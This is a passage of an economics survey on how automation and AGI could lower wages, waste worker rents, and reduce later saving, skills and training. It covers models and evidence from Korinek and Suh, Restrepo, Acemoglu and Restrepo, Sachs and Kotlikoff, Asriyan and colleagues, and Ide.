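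Korinek and Suh also simulated the path over time, with people saving and investing. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before the process is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. With their parameters, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds from its initial level. Output grows faster and faster, eventually by 18% a year. Since the wage no longer rises and capital keeps accumulating, the labour share tends towards zero.

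More saving cannot prevent the collapse in wages under full automation, because extra capital does not make labour scarce when capital can do the same work. Saving can help if some tasks still require people. In another simulation, machines take over many tasks within a few years but leave a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse at first, but after about nine years there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages start to grow with output.

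Korinek and Suh add that society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and let wages keep rising. Slowing automation could also benefit workers considerably, but it would cause a growing loss of output.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do all work, but that each kind of work uses a certain amount of computing power, or *compute*. Output cannot keep growing without more *bottleneck* work, which Restrepo suggests includes energy production, logistics and science. Other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, is *supplementary*, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as compute.

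A worker's wage depends on how much compute their work saves. If replacing an hour of an accountant's most demanding work would take compute that could produce £30 worth of goods elsewhere, the accountant can earn £30 an hour. If better algorithms improve every kind of work equally, they do not lower the wage, because each unit of compute can also produce more elsewhere. But the wage does not rise as the economy grows, so owners of compute receive all the growth and the labour share again tends towards zero.

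This could take a long time. Restrepo puts an upper bound on the labour share by comparing human brains with machines, and cites estimates of at least 10^15 operations a second for a brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers together. Eight billion brains would then amount to at least 8 × 10^24, so compute would have to increase about eight thousandfold before the bound fell to one half, or eight millionfold with the highest estimate for the brain. The labour share could fall well before then for other reasons.

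Restrepo disagrees with Korinek and Suh about reserved jobs. In Restrepo's model, supplementary work left to humans cannot be a source of rising wages, because firms would automate it as soon as the wage exceeded the cost of the compute. Korinek and Suh assume that society forbids or refuses such automation. Whether the wages of human judges and priests would keep rising therefore depends on whether people would turn down a cheaper machine.

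The two models also seem to disagree about how far wages fall. Restrepo proves that workers' total pay never drops below its level before AGI. In the model, a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn more there than in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

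But this proof starts from an economy with no compute. In the simple example, the wage is 1 both before there are any machines and at the end, so Restrepo's guarantee holds even though workers have lost more than a third of their peak wage. Today's workers already benefit from capital that cannot yet do their jobs, which makes their labor scarce. Full automation removes the part of their pay that comes from this scarcity, and the guarantee does not cover that loss.

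Restrepo describes this loss in discussing the transition. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, firms automate each task only when compute has become cheap enough, and total wages rise smoothly, although particular groups of workers go through periods of falling pay. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can displace workers at once. When machines learn the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, that group's wage must drop, because its members have no task left to move to that machines can't do.

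Restrepo also concedes that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. In the earlier example, machines competed for land in this way, and the wage fell from 1 to 0.83. Restrepo replies that AGI might help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the total income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that gain could go to the owners of land and other scarce resources, and people who have only their labour to sell could end up worse off than if AGI had never existed. Ricardo made a similar point to McCulloch.

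## How automating well-paid jobs can lower output

In the competitive models, an employer who saves money by automating a task also raises total output, because the wage equals what the worker could produce in another job. But some jobs pay more than that, and the difference is called a worker rent. An employer who automates to avoid paying rents may lower total output.

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 130 in one job and earns 130. The same worker would produce and earn 100 in any other job. A machine can do the first job at a cost of 120, and the resources it uses could have produced goods worth 120 elsewhere. The employer installs the machine and saves 10.

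Before the change, the worker produced 130 and those resources produced 120, for a total of 250. Afterwards, the machine does the job worth 130 and the worker produces 100 elsewhere, for a total of 230. Net output falls by 20 because the machine uses resources worth 120 to free labour worth only 100.

Another firm hires the worker at once but pays 30 less, because it has only a less valuable job to offer. The original employer gains 10 and the worker loses 30. If competition then lowers the price of the product, the 10 goes to customers instead. Output falls even though there is no shortage of funds and nobody stops working.

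The same thing happens whenever the machine costs less than the worker's wage but more than the worker could produce elsewhere. In general,

change in net output = employer's saving − worker rent

The employer considers only the saving. In the table, the wage stays at 130 and the alternative at 100, while the cost of the machine varies.

| Cost of the machine | Employer's saving | Worker's loss | Change in net output |
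|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 120 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| 129 | 1 | 30 | −29 |

A machine that is much cheaper than the worker raises output even though the worker loses the rent. The machine that reduces output most is one that is only just worth installing. In a competitive market, this so-so automation would leave output almost unchanged, but when the worker earns a rent, it reduces output by nearly the whole rent.

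### Why firms automate high-rent jobs first

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds worker rents to a task-based model. Each group of workers has a base wage, which its members earn in jobs without rents. Other jobs pay the base wage times a fixed markup, or *wedge*, which would be 1.3 in the example above.

Union contracts, licensing rules or social norms can create a wedge. So can *efficiency wages*, which employers set high so that workers have something to lose if they shirk. Suppose a worker can make 30 on the side by neglecting the job, and the employer catches and dismisses half of those who do. A dismissed worker earns 100 elsewhere. At a wage of 130, shirking brings in 160 half the time and 100 the other half, or 130 on average, so the worker gains nothing by it. At any lower wage, the worker would earn more on average by shirking than by doing the job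 properly.

Employers hire too few people for high-rent jobs. They stop hiring when one more worker would add 130 to output, but the same worker adds only 100 elsewhere, so moving another worker into the job would raise output by 30. Many workers would like to move, but there are too few of these jobs. Wicksell's proof that machinery cannot lower output fails here because it relies on workers moving until every job pays the same.

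These are also the jobs that firms are keenest to automate. If a machine costing 120 could do either a job that pays 130 or one that pays 100, firms would install it only in the first. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that automation favours high-rent jobs in this way if the new machines suit well-paid and badly paid jobs equally. Too few people were doing the high-rent jobs already, and the machines push workers into jobs where they produce less. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting loss *rent dissipation*.

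In the simplest version of the model, with the ease of substitution between tasks that they assume, the average wage of a group changes by roughly

2 × growth in output − 2 × share of jobs automated − rent × share of jobs automated

The first two terms are the productivity and displacement effects. If firms automate 10% of a group's jobs, and those jobs paid 35% more than the group's average job, displacement lowers the group's wage by about 20% and lost rents lower it by another 3.5%. Other groups share some of the displacement effect, because the displaced workers now cost less to hire and take over some of those groups' tasks. The displaced group bears the entire loss of rents.

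### Evidence from the United States, 1980–2016

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. They compared each group's wages in the 1980 census with its wages in surveys from 2015–2017.

They could not directly observe which tasks machines had taken over, so they estimated how far robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had lowered labour's share of income in each of 49 industries. They then assigned the loss to the groups that did the routine jobs in those industries. By this measure, automation took over 15–20% of the work of groups with middle or slightly lower wages, but little of the work of people with postgraduate degrees. When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its wage fell by nearly 20% relative to the other group's.

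Within each group, for every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16% among lower-paid members (the 5th to 40th percentiles) but by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, they fell by about as little as at the bottom. The model predicts this U-shaped pattern if the lowest-paid members had no rents to lose and some of the highest-paid had jobs that machines could not do.

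Acemoglu and Restrepo treated the fall in a group's wages at the 30th percentile as the fall in its base wage, and the rest of its average wage loss as lost rent. After adjusting for other influences, they found that losing 10% of its tasks to automation lowered a group's average wage by 15.3% through the base wage and 3.7% through lost rent. This implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37% more than the workers' alternatives.

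They also measured rents more directly by identifying which kinds of jobs paid rents and checking whether the affected groups had moved out of those jobs.

| Evidence used to measure rents | Estimated rent in automated jobs |
|---|---|
| Extra wage losses above the 30th percentile | 37% |
| Pay differences between industries and occupations within each group | 39% |
| Pay cuts of people who lost a job and found another | 20% |
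| How rarely people leave for another employer | 28% |
| How rarely people quit and become unemployed | 45% |

Their central estimate is 35%.

### How much of the gain was lost

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation added 3% to total factor productivity (TFP) between 1980 and 2016, but that moving workers into less productive jobs offset 2.7 points, or about 90%, of this gain, leaving 0.3%. If the rent in automated jobs was 20% instead of 35%, the loss offset about 60% of the gain and TFP rose by 1.3%.

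Even by these estimates, automation raised net output, which in this model equals consumption, by about 0.5% in the central case and 1.9% in the low-rent case. GDP rose by 14%, but it also counts the extra equipment that firms needed to replace people. Without the loss of rents, the average real wage would have risen by 4.5% rather than 0.5%, and men without a college degree would have lost 2.4% of their pay rather than 8%.

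The net gain is so small that it may be a loss. A typical case of automation raises output only if the employer's saving exceeds the rent. With a rent of 35%, a worker who could earn 100 elsewhere is paid 135, so the saving must be more than 35/135, or 26% of the wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume a saving of 30% in every industry, a figure taken from industrial robots in manufacturing because they had no detailed data on the savings from other technologies. A saving of 25% would have turned the small gain into a small loss. They calculate that with a rent of 50%, TFP would have fallen by 0.5% and the average wage by 0.7%.

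Most automation may have raised output despite the 60–90% figure. For example, when a machine costs 90, the employer saves 40 and the worker loses 30 in rent. The lost rent offsets 75% of the saving, but output still rises by 10. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the paper, Acemoglu says that "good automation at the margins is being bundled with not-so-good automation".

The model also leaves out two parts of Ricardo's problem. First, owners cannot gain while workers lose. Machines sell at cost and wear out within the period, so owners receive no net income, and the average wage changes by the same percentage as net output. Second, the model assumes that everyone stays employed. If the worker in the opening example stopped working instead of taking the job at 100, net output would fall by 120, not 20, although the free time would be worth something.

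### Whether the high pay was really rent

High pay may instead be a reward for skill. If a worker earns 130 because of an ability that any employer would pay for, the same person could produce 130 elsewhere, and replacing the worker with a machine that costs 120 raises output by 10. The best evidence on this comes from people who lost a job and found another, because it compares the same person's pay in both jobs. It also gives the lowest estimate in the table, 20%, which suggests that differences in skill may have inflated some of the others.

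High pay can also make up for danger or discomfort, and in that case automation can lower measured output and still be worthwhile. Suppose that 30 of the 130 compensates for dangerous work. Measured output still falls by 20 when the machine takes over, because the national accounts do not measure danger. But the worker is no worse off in a safe job at 100, so the net effect is a real gain of 10, the employer's saving.

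Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove this kind of pay from their measures. The estimate from wage losses within groups fell from 37% to 28%, while the estimates from pay differences and job losses hardly changed. The correction is rather crude because the survey was only large enough to compare industries, so it misses differences between dangerous and safe jobs in the same industry.

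The evidence on quitting is more convincing. People quit well-paid jobs less often than other jobs, and they would have little reason to stay longer if the higher pay only made up for bad conditions. The evidence is less reliable about the size of the pay advantage, because Acemoglu and Restrepo used the pay differences in the second row of the table to convert quit rates into a percentage of pay. However, they got a similar figure, 31%, when they used another study's estimate of how quitting responds to pay.

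The estimate from wage losses within groups is fragile because it depends on treating people at the 30th percentile as having no rents. If the cut-off is the 20th percentile, the strictest version of the test gives a rent of 19%, or 7% after the correction for working conditions, and neither is clearly different from zero. With the 40th percentile, the figures are 41% and 30%. The strictest version also adjusts for the share of each group that worked in manufacturing, which may hide part of the effect, since many of the well-paid jobs that disappeared were in factories.

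### What happens if workers accept less

The worker in the opening example could offer to stay for 115. The employer would then save 15 instead of 10, and the worker would still earn 15 more than elsewhere. The employer would not install the machine, so output would not fall. But the worker's pay would still fall by 15, so a machine can lower wages without anyone using it.

Economists call bargaining *efficient* when employers and workers settle pay and employment together and miss no deal that would benefit both. Under efficient bargaining, the worker in the example would lose the job only to a machine that cost less than 100, and automation would always raise output. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result does not hold under efficient bargaining. But it can hold even if wages are not completely rigid. For example, a worker who could accept 125 but no less would still lose the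 job to a machine that costs 120.

In practice, several things can prevent a deal. A national union contract may not let one factory cut its pay. Under efficiency wages, the employer would have good reason to refuse a worker's offer to work for 115. The worker could make 122.50 on average by shirking at that wage, so a promise to work hard would not be believable.

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the affected groups moved out of high-rent jobs, and that these moves alone account for a loss of rents about as large as the one they inferred from wages. Most workers would have stayed in the same industries and occupations if they had kept their jobs by accepting lower pay, so the moves are good evidence that wages did not adjust enough to save the jobs. They do not show that each machine was wasteful, because workers would also have had to move if the machines had cost less than 100.

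The effect may also shrink over time. If firms automate the jobs with the highest rents first, later automation removes less rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo found some signs that the losses were larger early in the period, but they do not consider this conclusive.

### Taxes that favour equipment

Taxes can distort an employer's choice in a similar way. Suppose a worker costs an employer 100 but takes home only 74.50 after a tax of 25.5%. A machine can do the job for 99, so the employer installs it and saves 1. If the worker finds another job that is just as productive, the economy gains. But automation reduces the demand for labour, and people who were barely willing to work for 74.50 may stop working when pay falls. The economy has then spent resources worth 99 to give someone free time they value at about 74.50.

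Unlike a rent, a tax on all labour does not make one job more productive than another, so automation does harm by reducing employment. A lower tax on machines makes this harm more likely, because a machine can then undercut a worker even if it uses more resources.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American taxes take 25.5% of the return to labour, or 33.5% including the benefits people lose when they work. The effective tax on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner.

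They calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would reduce the number of automated tasks by 4.1%, raise employment by 4% and increase the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. The overall benefit to people would be much smaller than the rise in employment, equivalent to 0.38% of consumption, partly because the new workers would give up free time.

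These results depend heavily on how much saving and investment respond to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds about as much as the supply of labour. In the discussion published with the paper, Lawrence Katz objected that capital can easily move abroad, and Robert Hall suggested that the best tax on capital would be only about 10% if its supply were perfectly elastic. Equipment was already taxed at about that rate in the 2010s, so in that case there would be little reason to raise the tax, although the tax on labour might still be too high.

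Another commentator, Eric Zwick, argued that the effective tax on equipment was probably higher than they had estimated, because early deductions were temporary and firms that use them have less to deduct later. This objection is now weaker. A 2025 law again lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once, as the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) explains, and Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a research group, notes that the change is permanent.

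The Tax Foundation denies that the tax code favours automation, because firms can always deduct their workers' pay in full but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. This is true of the tax on firms' profits, but it leaves out the taxes on workers' pay, which are the main reason labour appears more heavily taxed in the 2020 estimates. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, still describe capital income as taxed less than labour income, and expect this to limit the extra revenue the government would collect if AI made the economy grow quickly.

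It is less clear that tax breaks for equipment have reduced employment. Zwick cited his own research with James Mahon, which found that firms that bought more equipment because of early deductions also increased their total wage payments. He also cited a study which found that such firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite a comparison of American counties, which found that counties that stood to gain more from the deductions had 2% higher employment afterwards and no change in wages.

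Some automation may still be wasteful despite these findings, because the same tax break applies to a better drill for a worker who already uses one and to a robot that replaces the worker. To discourage only the second kind of equipment, Acemoglu and colleagues propose an extra tax of about 10% on equipment that takes over tasks in which people still have an advantage. They estimate that this would raise employment by 1.1% even if other taxes stayed the same. Katz and Zwick doubted that tax officials could tell the two kinds of equipment apart, and Zwick expected the tax to create a lot of accounting work.

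## How automation can reduce later saving and skills

Most of the losses described so far begin when firms build or install machines, but automation can also cause losses a generation later if it reduces how much young people save or learn. Economists study this with *overlapping-generations models*, in which everyone lives for two periods of perhaps twenty to forty years each. The young work for wages, and what they save or learn becomes the capital or experience that the economy uses when they are old. A new machine can therefore raise output at first, while the economy still has the capital and skills built up before it arrived, and lower output once a poorer or less experienced generation takes over.

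### When the young save less

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, assume that everyone starts out unskilled. The young save half their wage and invest it partly in machines and partly in their own training. Machines do the same work as unskilled people, but skilled people are still necessary:

output = 10 × (workers + *u* × machines)^0.6 × skills^0.4

Here *u* is the number of unskilled workers that one machine can replace. (The paper's text gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results come from 0.6 and 0.4.) Machines and skills last for one period. The table shows what happens when *u* unexpectedly rises from 1 to 10.

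| | Before | First period | Second period | Third period onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled wage | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output before depreciation | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |

Output nearly triples at first, because the old still own the machines and skills they paid for with their earlier, higher wages. But the young now earn half as much, so they save half as much, and the next generation has far fewer machines and skills. The people who were old when the machines improved are better off, but every later generation has lower lifetime welfare than before.

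Output still ends up 25% higher than it began, but the wage bill, including the return on skills, falls by 10%, and the labour share drops from 68% to 49%. So despite the paper's title, wages shrink in its example while output grows, whereas Ricardo described a fall in output.

Output can fall in a simpler model from Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*. Firms can make the same product in two ways. People can make it with ordinary machines, or robots can make it without any people. Each unit of capital in robots returns *θ* units of output over a generation. Investors put their money wherever it earns most, so when *θ* rises, they take capital out of ordinary machines until those return *θ* as well. Each worker then has less equipment, and the wage falls:

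wage = (1 − *ε*) × (*ε*/*θ*)^(*ε*/(1 − *ε*))

*ε* measures how important ordinary machines are to the people who work with them. If it is one third, the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of *θ*. The next table assumes this value of *ε* and a saving rate of 20%. It sets the wage at 100 when *θ* is 2.5, where robots are only just worth using. The owners are the old, and their income, like output, is net of the capital that wears out.

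| Return on robots (*θ*) | Wage bill | Capital in the long run | Owners' income in the long run | Output in the first period | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 15.8 | 47.4 | 139.1 | 126.5 |
| 6.4 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 170.5 | 130 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 230 | 140 |

When *θ* rises to 4, output first goes up by 9, because the 20 units of capital already saved now earn more. But the young earn 79.1 and save only 15.8, so the next generation has less capital. In the long run, owners gain about 17, workers lose about 21, and output is 3.5 lower than before *θ* rose. As in Ricardo's argument, net produce rises while gross produce falls, but here there is no building period and everyone is in work.

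A larger improvement raises output, because the return on each unit of capital grows in proportion to *θ*, while wages and saving fall only in inverse proportion to its square root. With these numbers, output is lowest when *θ* is 4 and passes its old level at 6.4, but wages keep falling. Sachs and colleagues show that later generations are worse off over their lives whenever *ε*/(1 − *ε*) exceeds the saving rate. Here the ratio is 0.5 and the saving rate is 0.2, so people born after the change are worse off even when output reaches 140. If the young saved more than half their wages, better robots would raise both long-run output and welfare.

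Wages can recover in a second version of the model, where people spend a fixed share of their money on services that robots cannot provide. Modest improvements in robots still lower wages. But once robots are good enough to take over the other sector completely, everyone works in services, and the old spend part of their growing incomes there. This raises the price of services and with it wages, so the young save more, and their savings pay for more robots. With the parameters of the paper's first simulation, this growth sustains itself once capital in robots returns more than about 7.6 times its cost over a generation, or about 7% a year for thirty years. In one simulation, the economy alternates between good and bad generations before reaching sustained growth, and Sachs and colleagues call the path of welfare a "noisy U".

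The recovery depends on people continuing to want the services. If they would readily switch to goods made by robots, demand for human work would not rise. Sachs and colleagues therefore list close substitution between the two kinds of goods as a condition that makes harm more likely, along with low saving and a large role for ordinary machines.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar process with software. Skilled workers can write code or provide services, and firms combine code with physical capital to make goods. Code initially becomes useless after one generation, until a technical advance lets 70% of it survive into the next. Programmers benefit at first because they can sell something that lasts, but their successors have to compete with code that retired people wrote. The table shows the changes from the starting point at two saving rates.

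| | Young save 20% | Young save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wage in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |

At the lower saving rate, the stock of physical capital falls by about 65%, both because wages are lower and because savers spend part of their money on the rights to old code, which leaves less for new equipment. The second column shows that saving can prevent the harm, but hardly anyone saves 85% of what they earn over a working life.

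Easy substitution between machines and workers lowers wages, but in this model the substitution is between code and physical capital, and it helps maintain programmers' pay. If firms can easily use code in place of equipment, a growing stock of code remains useful even when equipment is scarce.

Benzell and colleagues point out that the labour share in the United States has fallen since the mid-1970s, as their model predicts, but many other theories predict this too. Their model also implies that capital should become scarce and interest rates should rise, whereas real interest rates have fallen a long way since the mid-1980s. They suggest that some other scarce input may have held rates down. This is possible, but without such an addition the model's most distinctive prediction does not fit the data.

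### Whether owners would save instead

In all three models the old spend everything they have before they die, so the country's capital comes entirely from young people's wages. But if parents cared about their descendants as much as themselves, they would see the high return on capital and leave more to their children. Benzell and colleagues accept that long-run output would not fall then.

They reply that the evidence against such altruism is very strong, citing studies of whether relatives share their resources. In an undated blog post, *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff adds that older generations spend their capital, or move it abroad for their heirs to spend if they own too much or fear that the government will take it.

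Families may well fall short of perfect altruism, but the old do not need to be very generous to keep output up. In the robot example with *θ* at 4, output would stay at 130 if each generation left 1.2 units of capital to heirs who kept it invested and did not save less as a result. That is under 2% of the 68 that the old would receive in retirement. Many rich people die with a larger share than this unspent, whether or not they meant to. The fall in total output therefore depends on owners saving almost nothing.

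Wages would fall even if owners saved more. Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018) note in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* that the wage in this model does not depend on how much capital the country has. Once robots are in use, people invest any extra savings in more robots, so ordinary machines stay as scarce as before. Saving by owners would protect output and increase their own incomes, but workers would still earn 79 instead of 100. Foreign investors could also make up for the missing capital, but they would take the return on it home.

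Governments could instead give the young more to save. In the 2015 paper by Sachs and colleagues, a tax of about 70% on the capital income of the old pays for a grant that keeps young people's incomes at their former level. Saving then does not fall, and every generation gains from the robots. Sachs and Kotlikoff propose that the government take a share of the machines once, when the old receive their windfall, and use most of the return to support each new generation of young people. In their example, the share is just over a fifth. Both schemes work by moving income from people who spend it to people who save part of it. They would work less well if owners could move their capital abroad, as Kotlikoff expects them to.

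### When machines do junior work

Later output also depends on what young people learn at work. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study careers in which people must do junior work before they can do senior work. Their result does not depend on anyone being short of money, since workers can borrow freely at the market interest rate.

Workers choose between two sectors. In the traditional sector, everyone earns 1 when young and 1 when old. In the modern sector, a worker has to be a junior first and can then become a senior, and pay depends on ability. Firms in the modern sector produce

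output = seniors^*α* × (juniors + machines)^(1 − *α*)

A machine that does the work of one junior costs *χ*. Firms use machines when *χ* is below 1 − *α*, which is what juniors earn without them. In the long run, wages per unit of ability are

junior wage = the smaller of *χ* and 1 − *α*

senior wage = *α* × ((1 − *α*)/junior wage)^((1 − *α*)/*α*)

If *α* is two thirds, juniors earn 0.333 and seniors 0.667 before automation. A machine that is 10% cheaper than a junior lowers the junior wage to 0.300 and raises the senior wage to 0.703, because seniors now have cheaper help. A full career still pays about the same in total, but workers earn more of it as seniors.

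People prefer to be paid early because they can save the money and earn a return. With the parameters that Asriyan and colleagues use to illustrate their model, savings roughly quadruple between youth and old age, which is about 7% a year over twenty years. Before automation, someone with an ability of 2.49 earns 0.83 as a junior and 1.66 as a senior, compared with 1 at both ages in the traditional sector. This person gives up 0.17 when young to gain 0.66 when old. The gain is 3.9 times the sacrifice, the same as the return on savings, so the two careers are equally attractive.

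After a 10% cost saving, the same person would have to give up 0.25 to gain 0.75. Because the gain is only three times the sacrifice, the person chooses the traditional sector and produces 2 over a lifetime, instead of about 2.5 in the modern sector. Long-run output falls if enough people make this choice.

| Cost saving from automation | Junior wage | Senior wage | Share of people choosing the modern sector | Long-run output |
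|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.667 | 75% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 0.703 | 65% | 98.2 |
| 30% | 0.233 | 0.797 | 44% | 93.5 |
| 60% | 0.133 | 1.054 | 24% | 89.5 |
| 90% | 0.033 | 2.108 | 15% | 103.3 |

The output figures subtract the cost of the machines. Output falls so far in this example because most people have similar abilities, so a small change in pay moves many of them to the other sector. But Asriyan and colleagues prove that so-so automation of junior work, which hardly reduces costs, lowers long-run output whatever the distribution of ability. Its direct gain in productivity is close to zero and therefore smaller than the loss from people changing careers. When automation reduces costs enough, the gain outweighs the loss.

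Automating senior work has the opposite effect. It lowers senior pay and raises junior pay, so people in careers that need experience earn more of their pay early, and more people enter those careers. Letting some people go straight into senior jobs does not solve the problem, and Asriyan and colleagues find that it can make the fall in output worse. These people skip the years of low junior pay, but they are less productive than experienced seniors.

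### Why the fall in output is still efficient

Asriyan and colleagues prove that the outcome is Pareto optimal, as Samuelson argued for Ricardo's case. Once junior pay has fallen, training for a senior job is an investment that earns less than the market rate of interest for the people who turn it down. They would be worse off if they trained, even though output would be higher.

The winners are workers who are already senior when the machines arrive. They receive the higher senior wage without having accepted the lower junior one. Output is also higher during their remaining working lives, because the economy still has all its experienced workers and the young people who choose traditional jobs immediately produce more. Preventing the later fall in output would reduce these seniors' gain or make someone else worse off.

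Later generations in the modern sector are worse off. People in the traditional sector save for old age, so they gain if the interest rate rises and lose if it falls. In the numerical example, the rate rises.

The conflict in this model is between generations of workers. Firms make no profit and machines sell at cost, so labour's share of net income stays at 100%. The older workers are the only counterpart to Ricardo's owners.

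### Robots and junior jobs in the United States

To estimate the size of the effect, Asriyan and colleagues fitted a version of the model to the United States in 1980, before industrial robots were common. The modern sector represents paid work, and the traditional sector represents home production by people outside the labour force. They classified occupations as junior or senior by the experience required, and estimated that robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones.

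In the model, if robots cut the cost of a task by 30%, total output, including what people produce at home, rises by about 2.6%. It would have risen by 3.5% if workers had chosen the careers in which they produced most over their lives, so the change in career choices removed about a quarter of the possible gain. GDP, which leaves out most work at home, rises by only about half a percentage point.

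Total output rises here, unlike in the earlier table with the same cost saving, because robots can do only some of the junior tasks. Once robots do all the tasks they can, juniors concentrate on the rest, and cheaper robots then make juniors more productive instead of undercutting them. If the cost saving is much smaller, output falls in this version too.

These figures are rough. Asriyan and colleagues assume a real interest rate of 10% a year, which they base on personal loans. A lower rate would weaken the effect, since workers would mind less about being paid late. In their model, robots raise the share of people outside the labour force by 4.5 percentage points. Among men aged 20 to 59, the actual share rose from 10.4% in 1980 to 15.0% in 2019, so robots would explain almost the entire increase. Asriyan and colleagues accept that other causes probably contributed, which suggests that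 the model exaggerates how readily people leave paid work.

The mechanism was also tested by comparing industries between 1970 and 2020. In some industries, robots threatened mainly younger workers' jobs, while in others the risk was more evenly spread across ages. Among industries with the same overall exposure to robots, those where the risk was one standard deviation more concentrated on the young lost about 10% more of their employment after 1980. Their workforces also grew older, and pay rose faster from year to year for workers who stayed.

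The rise in pay growth is the most useful of these findings, because it closely resembles the change in the timing of wages on which the theory depends. The ageing of the workforce is weaker evidence, since shrinking industries tend to hire fewer young people. The comparison also cannot show whether total output fell, because workers who avoided one industry may have built equally good careers in another. Some jobs that require little experience do not lead to better ones, and automating work that people would have done all their lives does not interrupt a career in the same way.

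### When trainees cannot pay for their training

Other economists think that automating junior work leads to less training than the people involved would themselves want. Gary Becker observed that firms have little reason to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms usually get around this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. A law firm can bill clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which pays for the associate's training. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer in return for training.

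Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* models how apprentices exchange work for training. Apprentices have no money and cannot make a binding promise to pay later, so they can pay for training only by working for less than their work is worth. AI makes apprentices less valuable by taking over simple tasks, but it can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives apprentices more to learn and more advanced work to do.

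Which effect is larger depends on how much a fully trained expert produces compared with a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI alone. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that training is certain to remain worthwhile for the employer if the expert produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much. Below that, employers may stop offering it. For example, if AI alone could do £100,000 worth of work a year, training would be sure to remain worthwhile as long as experts using AI produced more than about £272,000.

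Unlike the workers in Asriyan and colleagues' model, these apprentices would often choose the training if they could borrow to pay for it. Loans, subsidies or an enforceable agreement to stay on at lower pay could therefore make both sides better off. Luis Rayo also suggests that universities could teach more of the general principles people need to direct AI, so that graduates are worth more than AI alone from their first day.

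Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that learning can suffer even if every young person still finds a job. In this model, novices acquire the skill of whichever expert they work for. Each expert's project involves an amount *N* of routine work, machines do an amount *I* of it, and novices do the rest, so each expert employs *N* − *I* novices. The best experts pass their skills on to several people, while the worst find no one willing to work for a wage they can afford. The average skill rises from one generation to the next, and in the long run output grows by a factor of

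(*N* − *I*)^*θ*

Here *θ* measures how far the best experts are ahead of the others, not the return on robots. In Ide's illustration, *N* is 2.7, *I* is 1 and *θ* is 0.5, so each expert employs 1.7 novices and output grows by about 30% per generation.

Suppose machines take over another 0.2 of the routine work. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, output immediately rises by about 22%, partly because the machines are twice as productive as novices and partly because the best experts need fewer novices, which frees some to work for weaker experts, who can now start their own projects. But the novices who move learn less, so growth slows to about 22% per generation, and after four generations output is 5% lower than it would have been without the extra automation. Output is still growing, whereas Ricardo described an absolute fall.

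In Ide's model, the market fails because wages cannot go below zero. Novices would pay the best experts to take them on, but they have no money and cannot borrow against their skills, which a lender could not seize. Experts therefore ignore part of what novices would gain, and cut too many training places when machines can do the work. Ide notes early signs of weaker hiring of juniors in occupations exposed to AI, but nobody has yet tracked whom those juniors end up working for.

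The same technology could speed up learning if it allowed experts to run more projects. In the example, each expert would need to take on about 13% more projects to employ as many novices as before. Ide thinks this has not happened with AI so far, either because it saves experts too little time or because one person can supervise only so much.

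## Lost spending by displaced workers

In Ide's model, experts who use machines for routine work ignore what novices would have learned. Employers may also ignore what their workers would have bought. People who lose their jobs spend less, and all the firms they used to buy from share the loss. A firm that replaces a worker with AI therefore keeps the whole saving in wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales. If every firm does this, all of them can end up with lower profits than if they had replaced fewer workers.

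### Why firms automate more than suits them

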